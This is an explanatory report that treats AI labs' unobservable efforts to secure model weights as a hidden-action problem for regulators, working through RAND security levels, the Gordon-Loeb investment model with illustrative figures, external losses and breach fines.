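# Unobservable security effort at AI labs as a hidden-action problem for regulators

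## What a regulator can and cannot see of an AI lab's security

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies it can run the model. A regulator that wants labs to protect these files from theft faces a problem economists call hidden action, or moral hazard. The lab chooses how much care to take, other people bear much of the harm if it takes too little, and the regulator acting on their behalf cannot observe that choice.

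### Model weights and why thieves want them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training adjusts them over a long run of computing until the model performs well, so they hold the result of everything the lab spent on data, computers and research. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of that period. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. He also needs the model's architecture, the layout of calculations into which the weights fit, but he may be able to infer it from the weights.

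Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the lab's supervision. A lab that sells access over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's machines. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards the highest level of protection, said in the talk *Security* that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the lab's safety training.

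RAND knew of one leading model, or two by a looser count, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from three US agencies that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so the warning is evidence of demand for these models' capabilities but not of weight theft.

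Labs have secrets besides model weights, such as the research methods that make training work. These are harder to secure because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes, some can be passed on in a brief conversation. Weights are a definite object, often terabytes in size, so there is at least something specific for a lab to secure and a regulator to ask about.

### What security effort consists of

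Security effort is the money, staff time and inconvenience that a lab accepts to make theft less likely. Part of it is ordinary purchasing, such as encryption, guarded data centres and an on-call security team. Much of the rest constrains how people work. The lab limits who may access the weights and requires those people to work through a narrow software interface that lets them use the model without copying it. It logs every access and pays people to read the logs. It vets staff, and a lab defending itself against foreign intelligence services would also vet investors and occasionally test its employees' integrity.

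The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how strictly to protect model weights. Some thought weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought a cut that large was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about capping the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some thought a cap would be very useful and have almost no downside, while others thought it would be useless and severely harm legitimate work.

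Slower research may be the biggest drawback of tight security. Thiergart judged that strict compartmentalisation, under which employees know only their own part of a project, would reduce productivity too much, and that American security clearances take too long for the industry to accept. Little of this slowdown appears in a security budget. A lab can pay for a large security team, and so look secure in its accounts, while still letting every researcher download the weights because restrictions annoy them.

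### Inputs, strength and outcomes

A regulator could judge a lab's security by its inputs (budgets, headcounts and the list of controls), by the true strength of its defences (the chance that a given attacker would get the weights), or by its outcomes (the thefts that occur).

Inputs are the easiest part of a lab's security to see. Officials can demand a budget, read the policies and walk through the building. But more inputs do not always mean more protection. RAND's study distinguishes 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND warned that money spent on blocking one kind of route does not make up for a gap in another. One forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine undoes the other protections, and as late as May 2025 Thiergart said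 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Controls also work differently in practice than on paper. A rule that two people must approve each access adds little protection if the second approves without checking. An inspector who visits for a day will probably miss this, because the second person will check while being watched.

Sometimes the weakness is outside the lab. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through a contractor's access. This is less serious than copying the model's weights, but a regulator could not have identified the contractor as a weak point from Anthropic's own security budget.

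The regulator really cares about how strong a lab's security is, but nobody, including the lab, can measure that directly. The nearest substitute is a test in which hired or invited attackers try to break in. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) described such a break-in, carried out as part of a bug-hunting programme. A successful break-in proves that a hole existed, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the lab is secure, because the next attacker may be better or may hold a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to the software's maker. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several of these at any time. Even with a complete list of a lab's controls, experts could disagree about how well they would work. Some of RAND's experts thought a middling set of measures was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could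 seriously hinder the best-equipped states.

Security outcomes are also hard for a regulator to observe, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, a 2010 survey by Moore, notes that industrial espionage in general is hard to detect because the victim can still use the stolen information. Victims who do notice have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure may hurt their reputation and share price.

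Some people in the industry seem to have taken the lack of visible signs of theft as evidence that there was none. The Washington Times (2024) carried an account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which had assessed the labs for the US State Department. A security official at one lab had reportedly told an AI worker that Chinese theft was no concern because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The story is third-hand, but the inference is poor because, as Harris's colleague Jeremie Harris pointed out, it assumes that a spy service would show off what it stole.

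Outcomes are weak evidence of how careful a lab is. Suppose a careless lab has a 20 per cent chance of theft each year and a careful lab 2 per cent, and that only one theft in five is discovered and proved. The regulator then has a 4 per cent chance each year of learning of a theft at the careless lab and a 0.4 per cent chance at the careful one. The probability of a clean record over five years is 0.96⁵, about 82 per cent, for the careless lab and 0.996⁵, about 98 per cent, for the careful one. A regulator who initially thought a lab equally likely to be careless or careful would, after five clean years, put the chance of carelessness at 0.82/(0.82 + 0.98), or roughly 45 per cent, a shift of only five points. A proven theft in the first year would raise the estimate to about 91 per cent, but only after the weights had been stolen.

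### Hidden action and hidden information

Car rental is a case of hidden action. The customer decides how roughly to drive. The rental firm sees the mileage and the dents, but not whether the customer revved the cold engine hard every morning, and the wear may show only a year later, after forty other people have driven the car. Driving roughly saves the customer a little trouble, and the firm pays for most of the damage.

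In economists' terms, the principal is the party who wants care taken, and the agent is the party who chooses how much care to take. Here the regulator is the principal, acting for the public, and the lab is the agent. The regulator fits the role loosely in one respect: unlike a rental firm, which picks its customers and writes the contract, it did not hire the lab and has only the powers that a legislature gives it. The lab is also a principal to its own engineers, since its managers cannot check that every engineer follows the access rules.

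Hidden information, a separate problem from hidden action, concerns what the other party knows rather than what it does. Moore retells the standard example, George Akerlof's market for used cars. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so the bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000. The market fails because buyers cannot see the quality the cars already have, not because any seller has been careless.

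A regulator faces both hidden information and hidden action. The lab knows better than any outsider which of its systems are old, which teams ignore the rules and what the last internal test found. How much it does to fix these weaknesses is also hidden from the regulator. Getting the lab to disclose its weaknesses would reduce the hidden information but could leave the hidden action unchanged, because a lab can describe a weakness candidly and still decline to pay for the repair.

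### The loss that falls on other people

Hidden action is a problem mainly because part of the harm from a theft, the external loss, falls on people other than the lab. If the lab bore all the harm, it would have every reason to take the right amount of care, and nobody would need to watch. Moore traces many security failures to the fact that the organisations defending a system often do not bear all the harm when it fails. His examples include electricity companies that saved money by connecting their control systems to the internet, even though society would suffer most in an outage.

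The example lab is an invented lab that would lose $1 billion if its model were stolen, through lost business and a lost lead over competitors. The theft would also cost everyone else $9 billion, the external loss, for example through cyberattacks that the thief could not have carried out without the model. A lab that considers only its own losses when weighing a security measure therefore counts $1 of every $10 of harm. How much security it buys also depends on how quickly extra spending lowers the chance of theft, so finding the amount requires a calculation.

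The losses that a lab's security failures impose on outsiders are hard to price but easy to imagine. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, recounts a warning that the US National Security Agency gave on 2 December 2026 about undisclosed discoveries, made at leading AI companies, that threaten encryption. An adversary who stole such discoveries could in theory read large amounts of other people's data. Most of those people would have no dealings with the lab.

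Some risk is worth running. Moore notes that society could end online banking fraud by ending online banking, but would be worse off. A lab could likewise lock its weights in a vault and sell nothing. The difficulty is that the lab sets the level of risk even though others bear most of it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) gives both a respectable argument that labs already have enough reason to be careful and grounds for doubting it. The argument is that labs want to protect their property and reputation, several have published security commitments, and many have the money and skill to act without help. The grounds for doubt are that labs are racing one another, security slows them down, and a lab that believes its rivals are neglecting security has less reason to accept the delay. The argument from self-interest is most convincing when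 the likely thief is a commercial rival. An intelligence service that used a stolen model quietly might never lose the lab a customer, and it is also the most expensive kind of thief to protect against.

### RAND's security levels and where the labs stand

Most public discussion of lab security uses the five security levels that RAND proposed in a 2024 study. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop and has a benchmark list of measures. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 3 (SL3) has also taken every measure listed for SL1 and SL2.

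| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
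| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Expert judgement links the inputs on RAND's lists to the levels of strength its definitions describe. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. RAND said the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in 2024 it thought no one could reach SL5.

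No official record gives any lab's security level, so the public relies on estimates from people with varying access. In May 2025 Thiergart, who dealt with the companies, informally estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. Gladstone AI had published a harsher account the month before. According to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), the firm had extraordinary inside access and found serious weaknesses at every stage of model development, including some that could let an attacker paralyse a data centre for under $20,000. A lab could be vulnerable to that kind of sabotage and still guard its weights well. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the April 2026 incident at Anthropic, rated the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and described no inside access.

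The latest assessment became public on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts the companies at or just below SL3. Faisal's account attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. It also quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, within limits, but Anthropic conceded in its own August risk report, as Faisal relates it, that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-day attacks.

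These estimates agree well enough that it is fairly safe to conclude that in late 2026 the two companies could probably keep out most criminals but could not count on keeping out a capable state. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether security has improved since 2025, because different people made them with different access. They also measure the strength of a lab's security rather than the lab's effort. A lab may be at SL3 because it tried hard and the target was difficult, or because it stopped when the work became inconvenient. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more, and saw a mismatch between their talk of risk and their spending on cybersecurity. Anthropic says it is investing heavily, and an outsider who knows only the security level cannot tell which of them is right.

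## Estimating how much security a lab will buy and how much the public needs

A regulator that cannot see a lab's security effort can still estimate how much effort the lab has reason to make. Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (ACM Transactions on Information and System Security, 2002) provides the standard model, in which a firm keeps buying security until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. Adding other people's losses to the calculation gives the amount the public would want the firm to spend.

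### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model describes one firm protecting one set of information over one period. Someone attacks with probability t. If the firm has spent nothing on security, the attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm λ dollars. Gordon and Loeb combine the chance of an attack and its cost into a potential loss, L = tλ, so a firm that spends nothing expects to lose vL. We can reasonably assume that someone is always trying to attack a leading AI lab, which makes t equal to 1 and L equal to the cost of a theft.

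The breach function S(z, v) gives the chance that an attack succeeds when a firm with original vulnerability v spends z on security. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it. First, a system with no vulnerability stays that way whatever the firm spends. Their example is an inaccessible computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground. Second, a firm that spends nothing keeps its original vulnerability. Third, each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and enough spending can bring that chance as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero.

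The firm's expected net benefit is the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

This is greatest at the spending level z* where the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

−S_z(z*, v)L = 1

Here S_z is the rate at which the chance of a breach changes with spending. It is negative, hence the minus sign. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm spends nothing.

Getting numbers out of the model requires a formula for the breach function, and Gordon and Loeb studied two classes:

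- Class I: S = v/(αz + 1)^β
- Class II: S = v^(αz + 1)

The parameters α and β measure how productive spending is, with α above 0 and β at least 1. Under Class I, a firm spends more the more vulnerable it is, but under Class II, protecting a very vulnerable system is so expensive that the firm doesn't try. With α at 0.00001 and a potential loss of $400,000, a Class II firm spends nothing when its vulnerability v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a planned sale of a business unit, which may leak from so many places that guarding the secret costs too much. A lab with copies of its weights all over the company might decide the same about protecting them.

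### What the example lab buys

The example lab's figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of what any real lab spends or should spend. The lab's yearly chance of theft is 0.2/(1 + 0.05z), with z in millions of dollars, which is a Class I function with v = 0.2, α = 0.05 and β = 1. The first $20 million of yearly spending halves the chance of theft, from 20 to 10 per cent. The next $20 million lowers it only to 6.7 per cent.

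A theft would cost the lab $1 billion. If the lab already spends z million dollars a year on security, spending another million reduces its expected loss by 10/(1 + 0.05z)² million dollars. The lab stops adding security when this saving falls to $1 million, so (1 + 0.05z)² = 10 and z is about 43. It therefore spends $43 million a year and accepts a 6.3 per cent chance of theft, which is an expected loss of $63 million. Spending and expected loss together come to about $106.5 million a year.

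### The 37 per cent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both classes, z* is always less than vL/e, so the firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect if it did nothing. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved the result for any log-convex breach function, meaning one where an extra dollar never removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

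Let S* be the chance of a breach that remains at the best spending level, z*. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so it removes a share 1/(LS*) of the remaining chance. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so the original chance v must have been at least S* × e^u, where u = z*/(LS*). Rearranging gives z*/(vL) ≤ u × e^(−u). The right-hand side is largest at u = 1, where it equals 1/e.

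The 37 per cent figure is only a ceiling, though people sometimes quote it as a rule for setting budgets. For Class I functions with β = 1, like the example lab's, the ceiling is 25 per cent, and a firm reaches it only when αvL equals 4. The example lab has an αvL of 10 and spends 21.6 per cent of its $200 million expected loss. If it spent 37 per cent, or $74 million, its total yearly cost, including both security spending and the remaining expected loss, would be almost $10 million higher than necessary.

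### Adding the external loss

Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added the external loss to the calculation in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Journal of Information Security, 2015). The firm still counts only its own loss, but the public counts the total, so the most the public could want the firm to spend is 37 per cent of the total expected loss. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues point out in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (2021) that this ceiling is higher than the firm's own expected loss once the external loss exceeds about 172 per cent of the firm's.

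A theft from the example lab would cost others $9 billion, nine times the lab's own loss, for a total of $10 billion. Another million dollars of security therefore reduces the expected total loss by $100/(1 + 0.05z)² million. This saving equals the extra million spent when z is 180, so the public optimum is $180 million a year, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of theft. The ceiling is $736 million, about four times the optimum, so a regulator that set the lab's budget at the ceiling would demand far too much.

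| Yearly figures, illustrative | Lab's own choice | Public optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $43 million | $180 million |
| Chance of theft | 6.3% | 2% |
| Lab's expected loss | $63 million | $20 million |
| Other people's expected loss | $569 million | $180 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $676 million | $380 million |

If the lab spends $43 million a year on security rather than $180 million, it saves about $137 million but adds about $43 million to its own expected loss, a net gain of about $93.5 million a year. Underspending also raises expected harm to other people by $389 million a year, so society is about $296 million a year worse off. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 48 per cent at the lab's chosen spending and 18 per cent at the public optimum.

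These results depend heavily on the external loss, which is the least certain number in the example. The table below shows how they change as the external loss varies and everything else stays fixed.

| External loss | Public optimum, per year | Chance of theft at the optimum | What the lab saves per year by staying at $43 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $43 million | 6.3% | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $69 million | 4.5% | $8 million |
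| $3 billion | $106 million | 3.2% | $32 million |
| $9 billion | $180 million | 2.0% | $93.5 million |
| $24 billion | $296 million | 1.3% | $202 million |
| $99 billion | $612 million | 0.6% | $512 million |

The optimal security budget rises more slowly than the total loss, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. Raising the external loss from $9 billion to $99 billion multiplies the total loss by ten but the optimal budget by only 3.4.

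Real firms do seem to leave out external losses. Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives responsible for cybersecurity spending and found that they gave little if any consideration to harm outside the firm. These were not AI executives, and the leaders of some AI labs often talk about harm to the public. But modest concern would not close the gap. If the example lab counted a tenth of other people's losses as its own, it would spend about $67 million, still well short of $180 million.

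The lab's own loss could also be smaller than $1 billion. If it were $100 million or less, the first dollar spent on security would save the lab less than a dollar, so the lab would spend nothing. Gordon and colleagues studied major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase and found that such breaches often hurt a firm's earnings that year but usually had no significant long-term financial effect.

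### The shape of the breach function

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that the 37 per cent ceiling is not universal. It used the function S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is a budget large enough to remove the risk entirely. As k falls towards 2, the best spending level can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss. Without a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, k can fall towards 1 and the best level can approach 100 per cent. When k is near 1, each dollar buys almost the same reduction in risk, so a firm with good reason to start spending has good reason to continue until it has removed almost all the risk. Nobody can remove the risk of weight theft entirely, but Willemson explained how to adjust the 50 per cent example so that the risk never reaches zero.

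Another exception seems closer to the problem of protecting model weights. Krutilla and colleagues describe work by Hausken on functions in which returns to security spending rise before they fall. The best level of spending can then exceed 37 per cent, and it can jump when the firm's vulnerability changes slightly. Something like this happens if a lab has several open routes to its weights, because most of the benefit comes from closing the last one. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge in a later paper, *Investing in Cybersecurity*, that the rule does not always hold.

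Willemson's more serious objection was that there is no reason to think either of the original classes matches any real case. He later argued, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, that the assumptions also lack a condition on how a system's remaining vulnerability depends on its original vulnerability. Without that condition, a system that started out more vulnerable than another could end up less vulnerable after the same spending.

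Nobody can currently fit a breach function for weight theft to data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, and RAND counted only one or two leaks, far too few to estimate the function.

The public optimum depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose the example lab's chance of theft is instead 0.2 × e^(−0.05z), a Class II function with the same starting point and the same benefit from the first dollar. The lab now spends $46 million, about the same as before, and has a 2 per cent chance of theft. The public optimum falls to $92 million, with a 0.2 per cent chance of theft. Even a regulator who learned that the lab spends about $45 million could not tell which curve was right, and so would not know whether the public needed twice or four times as much security spending.

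### Attackers who respond to defences

A thief can look at a lab's defences before deciding whether to attack, but Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender spends first and the attacker then chooses how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c, and success is worth G. The attacker stays away if the chance of success per attempt is below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is roughly c/G when c is small compared with G. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to get below this threshold the price of deterrence.

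Extra security spending can increase the number of attacks before it reduces them. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a successful attack is worth ten times what an attempt costs the attacker, each attempt initially has a 75 per cent chance of success, and the defender stands to lose 10 units. As the defender's spending rises to about 2 units, the attacker makes more attempts because each is less likely to work. Beyond that the attacker makes fewer, and gives up at about 7 units. The defender does best by spending enough to deter attacks entirely, spending some smaller amount, or spending nothing, and a small change in the starting vulnerability can alter which is best. Ebel and Mitra found that the best spending level is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's and can approach the whole potential loss.

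If deterrence cost the example lab $300 million a year, the lab would not pay for it, because it expects to lose only $200 million a year with no security. The public would want the lab to pay, because $300 million is less than the $380 million combined cost of theft and security at the optimum calculated above.

Deterrence is probably realistic against criminals and less so against states. If a state valued the weights at $1 billion and an attempt cost it $10 million, it would keep trying as long as each attempt had more than about a 1 per cent chance of success. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reports a similar limit for a defender that can invest in discovery and in repair. Across 25,921 combinations of costs, deterrence was the best policy only when discovery or repair was cheap enough. In one intermediate case, the defender did best by investing in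 both, and the attacker still succeeded a third of the time. Heavy spending by a lab is therefore not evidence that attacking it has become unprofitable.

With several targets, one firm's security also affects the others through attackers' choices. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, assumed that attackers spread their attacks evenly because they cannot tell which targets are weak. Better security at one firm then makes attacking less profitable, which benefits every other firm. Each firm ignores this benefit and spends too little, even if it bears the whole cost of a breach of its own systems. Pym and colleagues see this as a reason for minimum spending levels.

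The assumption fits AI labs poorly. There are only a few leading labs, and a capable thief can probably judge which is easiest to rob. A lab that tightens its security may therefore divert the thief to a rival. Krutilla and colleagues note this possibility, citing earlier work by Farrow and Szanton. Part of the lab's spending would then protect the lab without protecting the public. This is a reason to raise standards at all the leading labs together and to be cautious about an optimum worked out for one lab alone.

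### Clusters, lumps and lasting equipment

Attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a software flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the model so that each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely and the firm adjusts its spending as they arrive. The firm's net benefit was up to 15 per cent higher than with the best constant rate of spending, but anticipating clusters contributed little to this gain. The firm did less than 1 per cent better than one that ignored clustering but planned for the correct average of about 61 attacks a year. It did 8 to 11 per cent better than a firm that had no security to begin with and assumed only 27 attacks a year.

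Callegaro and colleagues assumed frequent attacks, an average loss of $10,000 per successful attack, and a firm that sees every attack as it happens. Theft of model weights is much rarer and would cause a much larger loss, and the lab may not notice the attempts. Still, the comparison suggests that a regulator should worry more about the average chance of theft than about the timing of attacks.

Security investments that can't be made in small increments are a bigger problem for the model's smooth curves. A lab cannot usefully buy a tenth of an isolated network, for example. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) added steps to the model to study a planned Japanese scheme that rates firms' security from three stars to five. A firm compares whole steps and may stop at a low one if the next would bring in too little new business to justify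 its cost. In the paper's simulations, large subsidies for the lowest rating could make firms less inclined to go further.

Suppose the example lab already spends $43 million and can improve its security only by buying one large package that cuts the chance of theft from 6.3 to 2 per cent. The package is worth $43 million a year to the lab and $432 million a year to everyone together, including the lab. If its annual price falls between those two figures, the lab will turn it down even though the public would want the lab to buy it.

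The original model covers a single period, but equipment and training last for more than a year. Krutilla and colleagues treated security as a stock of assets that wears out and has to earn a return. If the example lab's assets lose 30 per cent of their value each year and it requires a 10 per cent return, it will hold $80 million of them and face a 4 per cent chance of theft. The public would want it to hold $296 million, which would lower the chance to 1.3 per cent. Yearly replacement would cost $24 million for the lab's preferred stock and $89 million for the public's. Both budgets are smaller than in the one-period model, but the public's is still almost four times the lab's.

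### Losses that nobody can price

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They assumed that the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to losing $1 million for certain. They thought this unrealistic for immense losses and noted that a risk-averse firm would spend more. Much of the harm people fear from the theft of model weights is of the kinds they excluded. If the public is especially averse to catastrophe, $180 million is too low for the example lab even if the estimate of the external loss is accurate.

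Gordon and colleagues' survey found that all firms had trouble estimating what future breaches would cost, and that chief financial officers were less confident about it than the executives who ran information systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft from an AI lab could endanger the developer's business, wipe out years of a country's technological lead, and allow the thief to distribute a version of the model without safeguards. These losses are even harder to estimate, because only the damage to the business has anything like a market price.

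The loss from a theft could also shrink. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the computing used to train leading models stops growing while the computing used to run them rises a hundredfold. A thief would then avoid only the cost of training and would still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model. The cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of about four each year, so a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, would cost about $5 million to match two years later. This is a good reason to expect less commercial damage in such a future, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since someone planning a single attack would not need to run the model on a commercial scale.

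A regulator does not need a precise estimate of the external loss to do better than leaving the lab alone. Suppose it requires the example lab to spend $180 million because it believes the external loss is $9 billion. If the true loss is $24 billion, the requirement still achieves 93 per cent of the benefit of the best budget. The requirement is worth having as long as the true loss is more than about $2.2 billion. Below that, the extra security costs more than the harm it prevents. These figures assume that the regulator has the right breach function, which is harder to know than the external loss.

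### Using the estimates when effort is hidden

A regulator can use the lab's own costs and losses to predict that it will spend $43 million, without observing anything the lab does. Checking whether the lab has raised its spending towards $180 million is much harder.

A lab's accounts would show how much it spent on security but not how well it spent it, and the model assumes that every dollar goes where it does the most good. If the lab spent $180 million and half of it achieved nothing, the chance of theft would be 3.6 per cent instead of 2. Gordon and Loeb also acknowledge that they did not model conflicts between a firm's senior managers and its security chief, so a budget that managers approve in good faith may still produce less security than the formula implies. Waiting for thefts would not help the regulator much either. If it learns of one theft in five, it would wait an average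 of 79 years for a proven theft from a lab spending $43 million and 250 years for one from a lab spending $180 million.

The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. As long as extra security reduces the total risk and does not just move the thief to another lab, the public wants at least as much of it as the lab does, whether the breach function is smooth or lumpy. The size depends on numbers that the regulator has to guess. With the original breach function, a lab ordered to spend $180 million gains by disobeying unless it expects disobedience to cost it more than $93.5 million a year. With the Class II function, the order would be for $92 million and the threshold would be $28 million a year. In the original example, the lab's compliance benefits society by $296 million a year, so an enforcement regime that costs more than this to run would do more harm than the underspending.

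## Checking whether fines for breaches can close the gap

A regulator that cannot check how well a lab spends its security budget could instead fine the lab if its model weights are stolen. The lab would owe the fine whenever a theft is discovered, however careful it had been, so nobody would have to judge its effort. If the fine is large enough, the lab has a financial reason to spend as much on security as the public would want.

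### The size of the fine

If every theft came to light, the right fine would equal the external loss. The example lab would pay $9 billion after a theft on top of its own $1 billion loss, and a lab that faces the full $10 billion of harm chooses to spend $180 million a year. When some thefts stay hidden, the fine has to be larger to make up for the ones that go unpunished:

breach fine = external loss / detection probability

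Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit the economist Becker with emphasising it in 1968. For the example lab, the formula gives $9 billion divided by 0.2, or $45 billion.

To see how the fine works, let F be its size in millions of dollars. The lab now picks its yearly security spending, z, to minimise

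z + [0.2/(1 + 0.05z)] × (1,000 + 0.2F)

The minimum is where (1 + 0.05z)² = 10 + 0.002F. When F is 45,000, the right-hand side is 100 and z is 180, which is the public optimum. A regulator that did not account for undetected thefts and set the fine at $9 billion would get only $86 million of security.

A breach fine is attractive because the regulator needs little information to set it. As Polinsky and Shavell point out, a fine imposed regardless of fault requires an estimate of the harm, while a fine for carelessness also requires knowing what it would have cost to avoid the harm. The regulator must estimate the external loss and the detection probability, but it doesn't need to know the breach function. If the lab knows its own defences, a $45 billion fine leads it to spend the publicly optimal amount, whether that is $180 million a year or, under the alternative breach function, $92 million.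 The fine also gives the lab no reason to buy controls that look good but do nothing.

At the optimum, the lab would pay an average of $180 million a year in fines, as much as it spends on security. It would pay nothing in almost every year and $45 billion about once in 250 years.

Some shortfall from this ideal is acceptable because catching offenders costs money. Polinsky and Shavell show that a government choosing both the fine and its spending on detection should stop a little short of full deterrence. A real fine should therefore be judged by how far short it would fall.

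### What the lab can pay

A regulator cannot collect more in fines than a lab has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and treats the liability as if it were $30,000. Lawyers call people and companies in this position judgment-proof. Shavell proved that when liability does not depend on fault, they take no care if their assets are low enough, and take more care the more they have to lose.

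The table applies this to the example lab, assuming the lab can always bear its own $1 billion loss. Moving to the public optimum would bring a benefit of $296 million a year, and the last column shows how much of that the fine would secure.

| Most the lab can pay as a fine | Security spending, per year | Chance of theft | Share of the benefit secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $43 million | 6.3% | None |
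| $5 billion | $69 million | 4.5% | 54% |
| $10 billion | $90 million | 3.7% | 75% |
| $20 billion | $121 million | 2.8% | 92% |
| $45 billion | $180 million | 2.0% | All |

A lab whose assets cover less than a quarter of the ideal fine would still achieve three-quarters of the benefit, because the first improvements in security are the most productive. This assumes that regulators catch one theft in five, which is doubtful.

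AI labs vary a lot in their ability to pay such sums. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and would survive. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly would not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, or the investors might have pulled out. Both companies have grown enormously since, so $20 billion probably threatens them less now.

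A $45 billion fine after a theft would be harder for a lab to pay. Trout notes that a start-up's assets are mostly algorithms, reputation and skilled staff, and that Californian law lets the staff leave for a competitor. The fine would also come due just after the lab's most valuable property had been stolen, when raising money from investors would be hard.

Some evidence suggests that companies do respond to limited liability in this way. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of it. In theory, there is also a small effect in the other direction, because a lab can't lose money in a bankruptcy if it has already spent it on security, which makes security slightly cheaper. For the example lab, the discount would be about one cent in the dollar, because its chance of a fine in any year is only about 1 per cent.

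A lab might also keep its weights in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to parent companies and others who have money at stake and can control the risk. Shavell (2005) analyses another remedy, requiring anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to hold a minimum amount of assets. This looks expensive for AI labs. If holding $45 billion in reserve instead of investing it cost the example lab 1 per cent a year, the cost would be $450 million, more than the $296 million benefit of better security.

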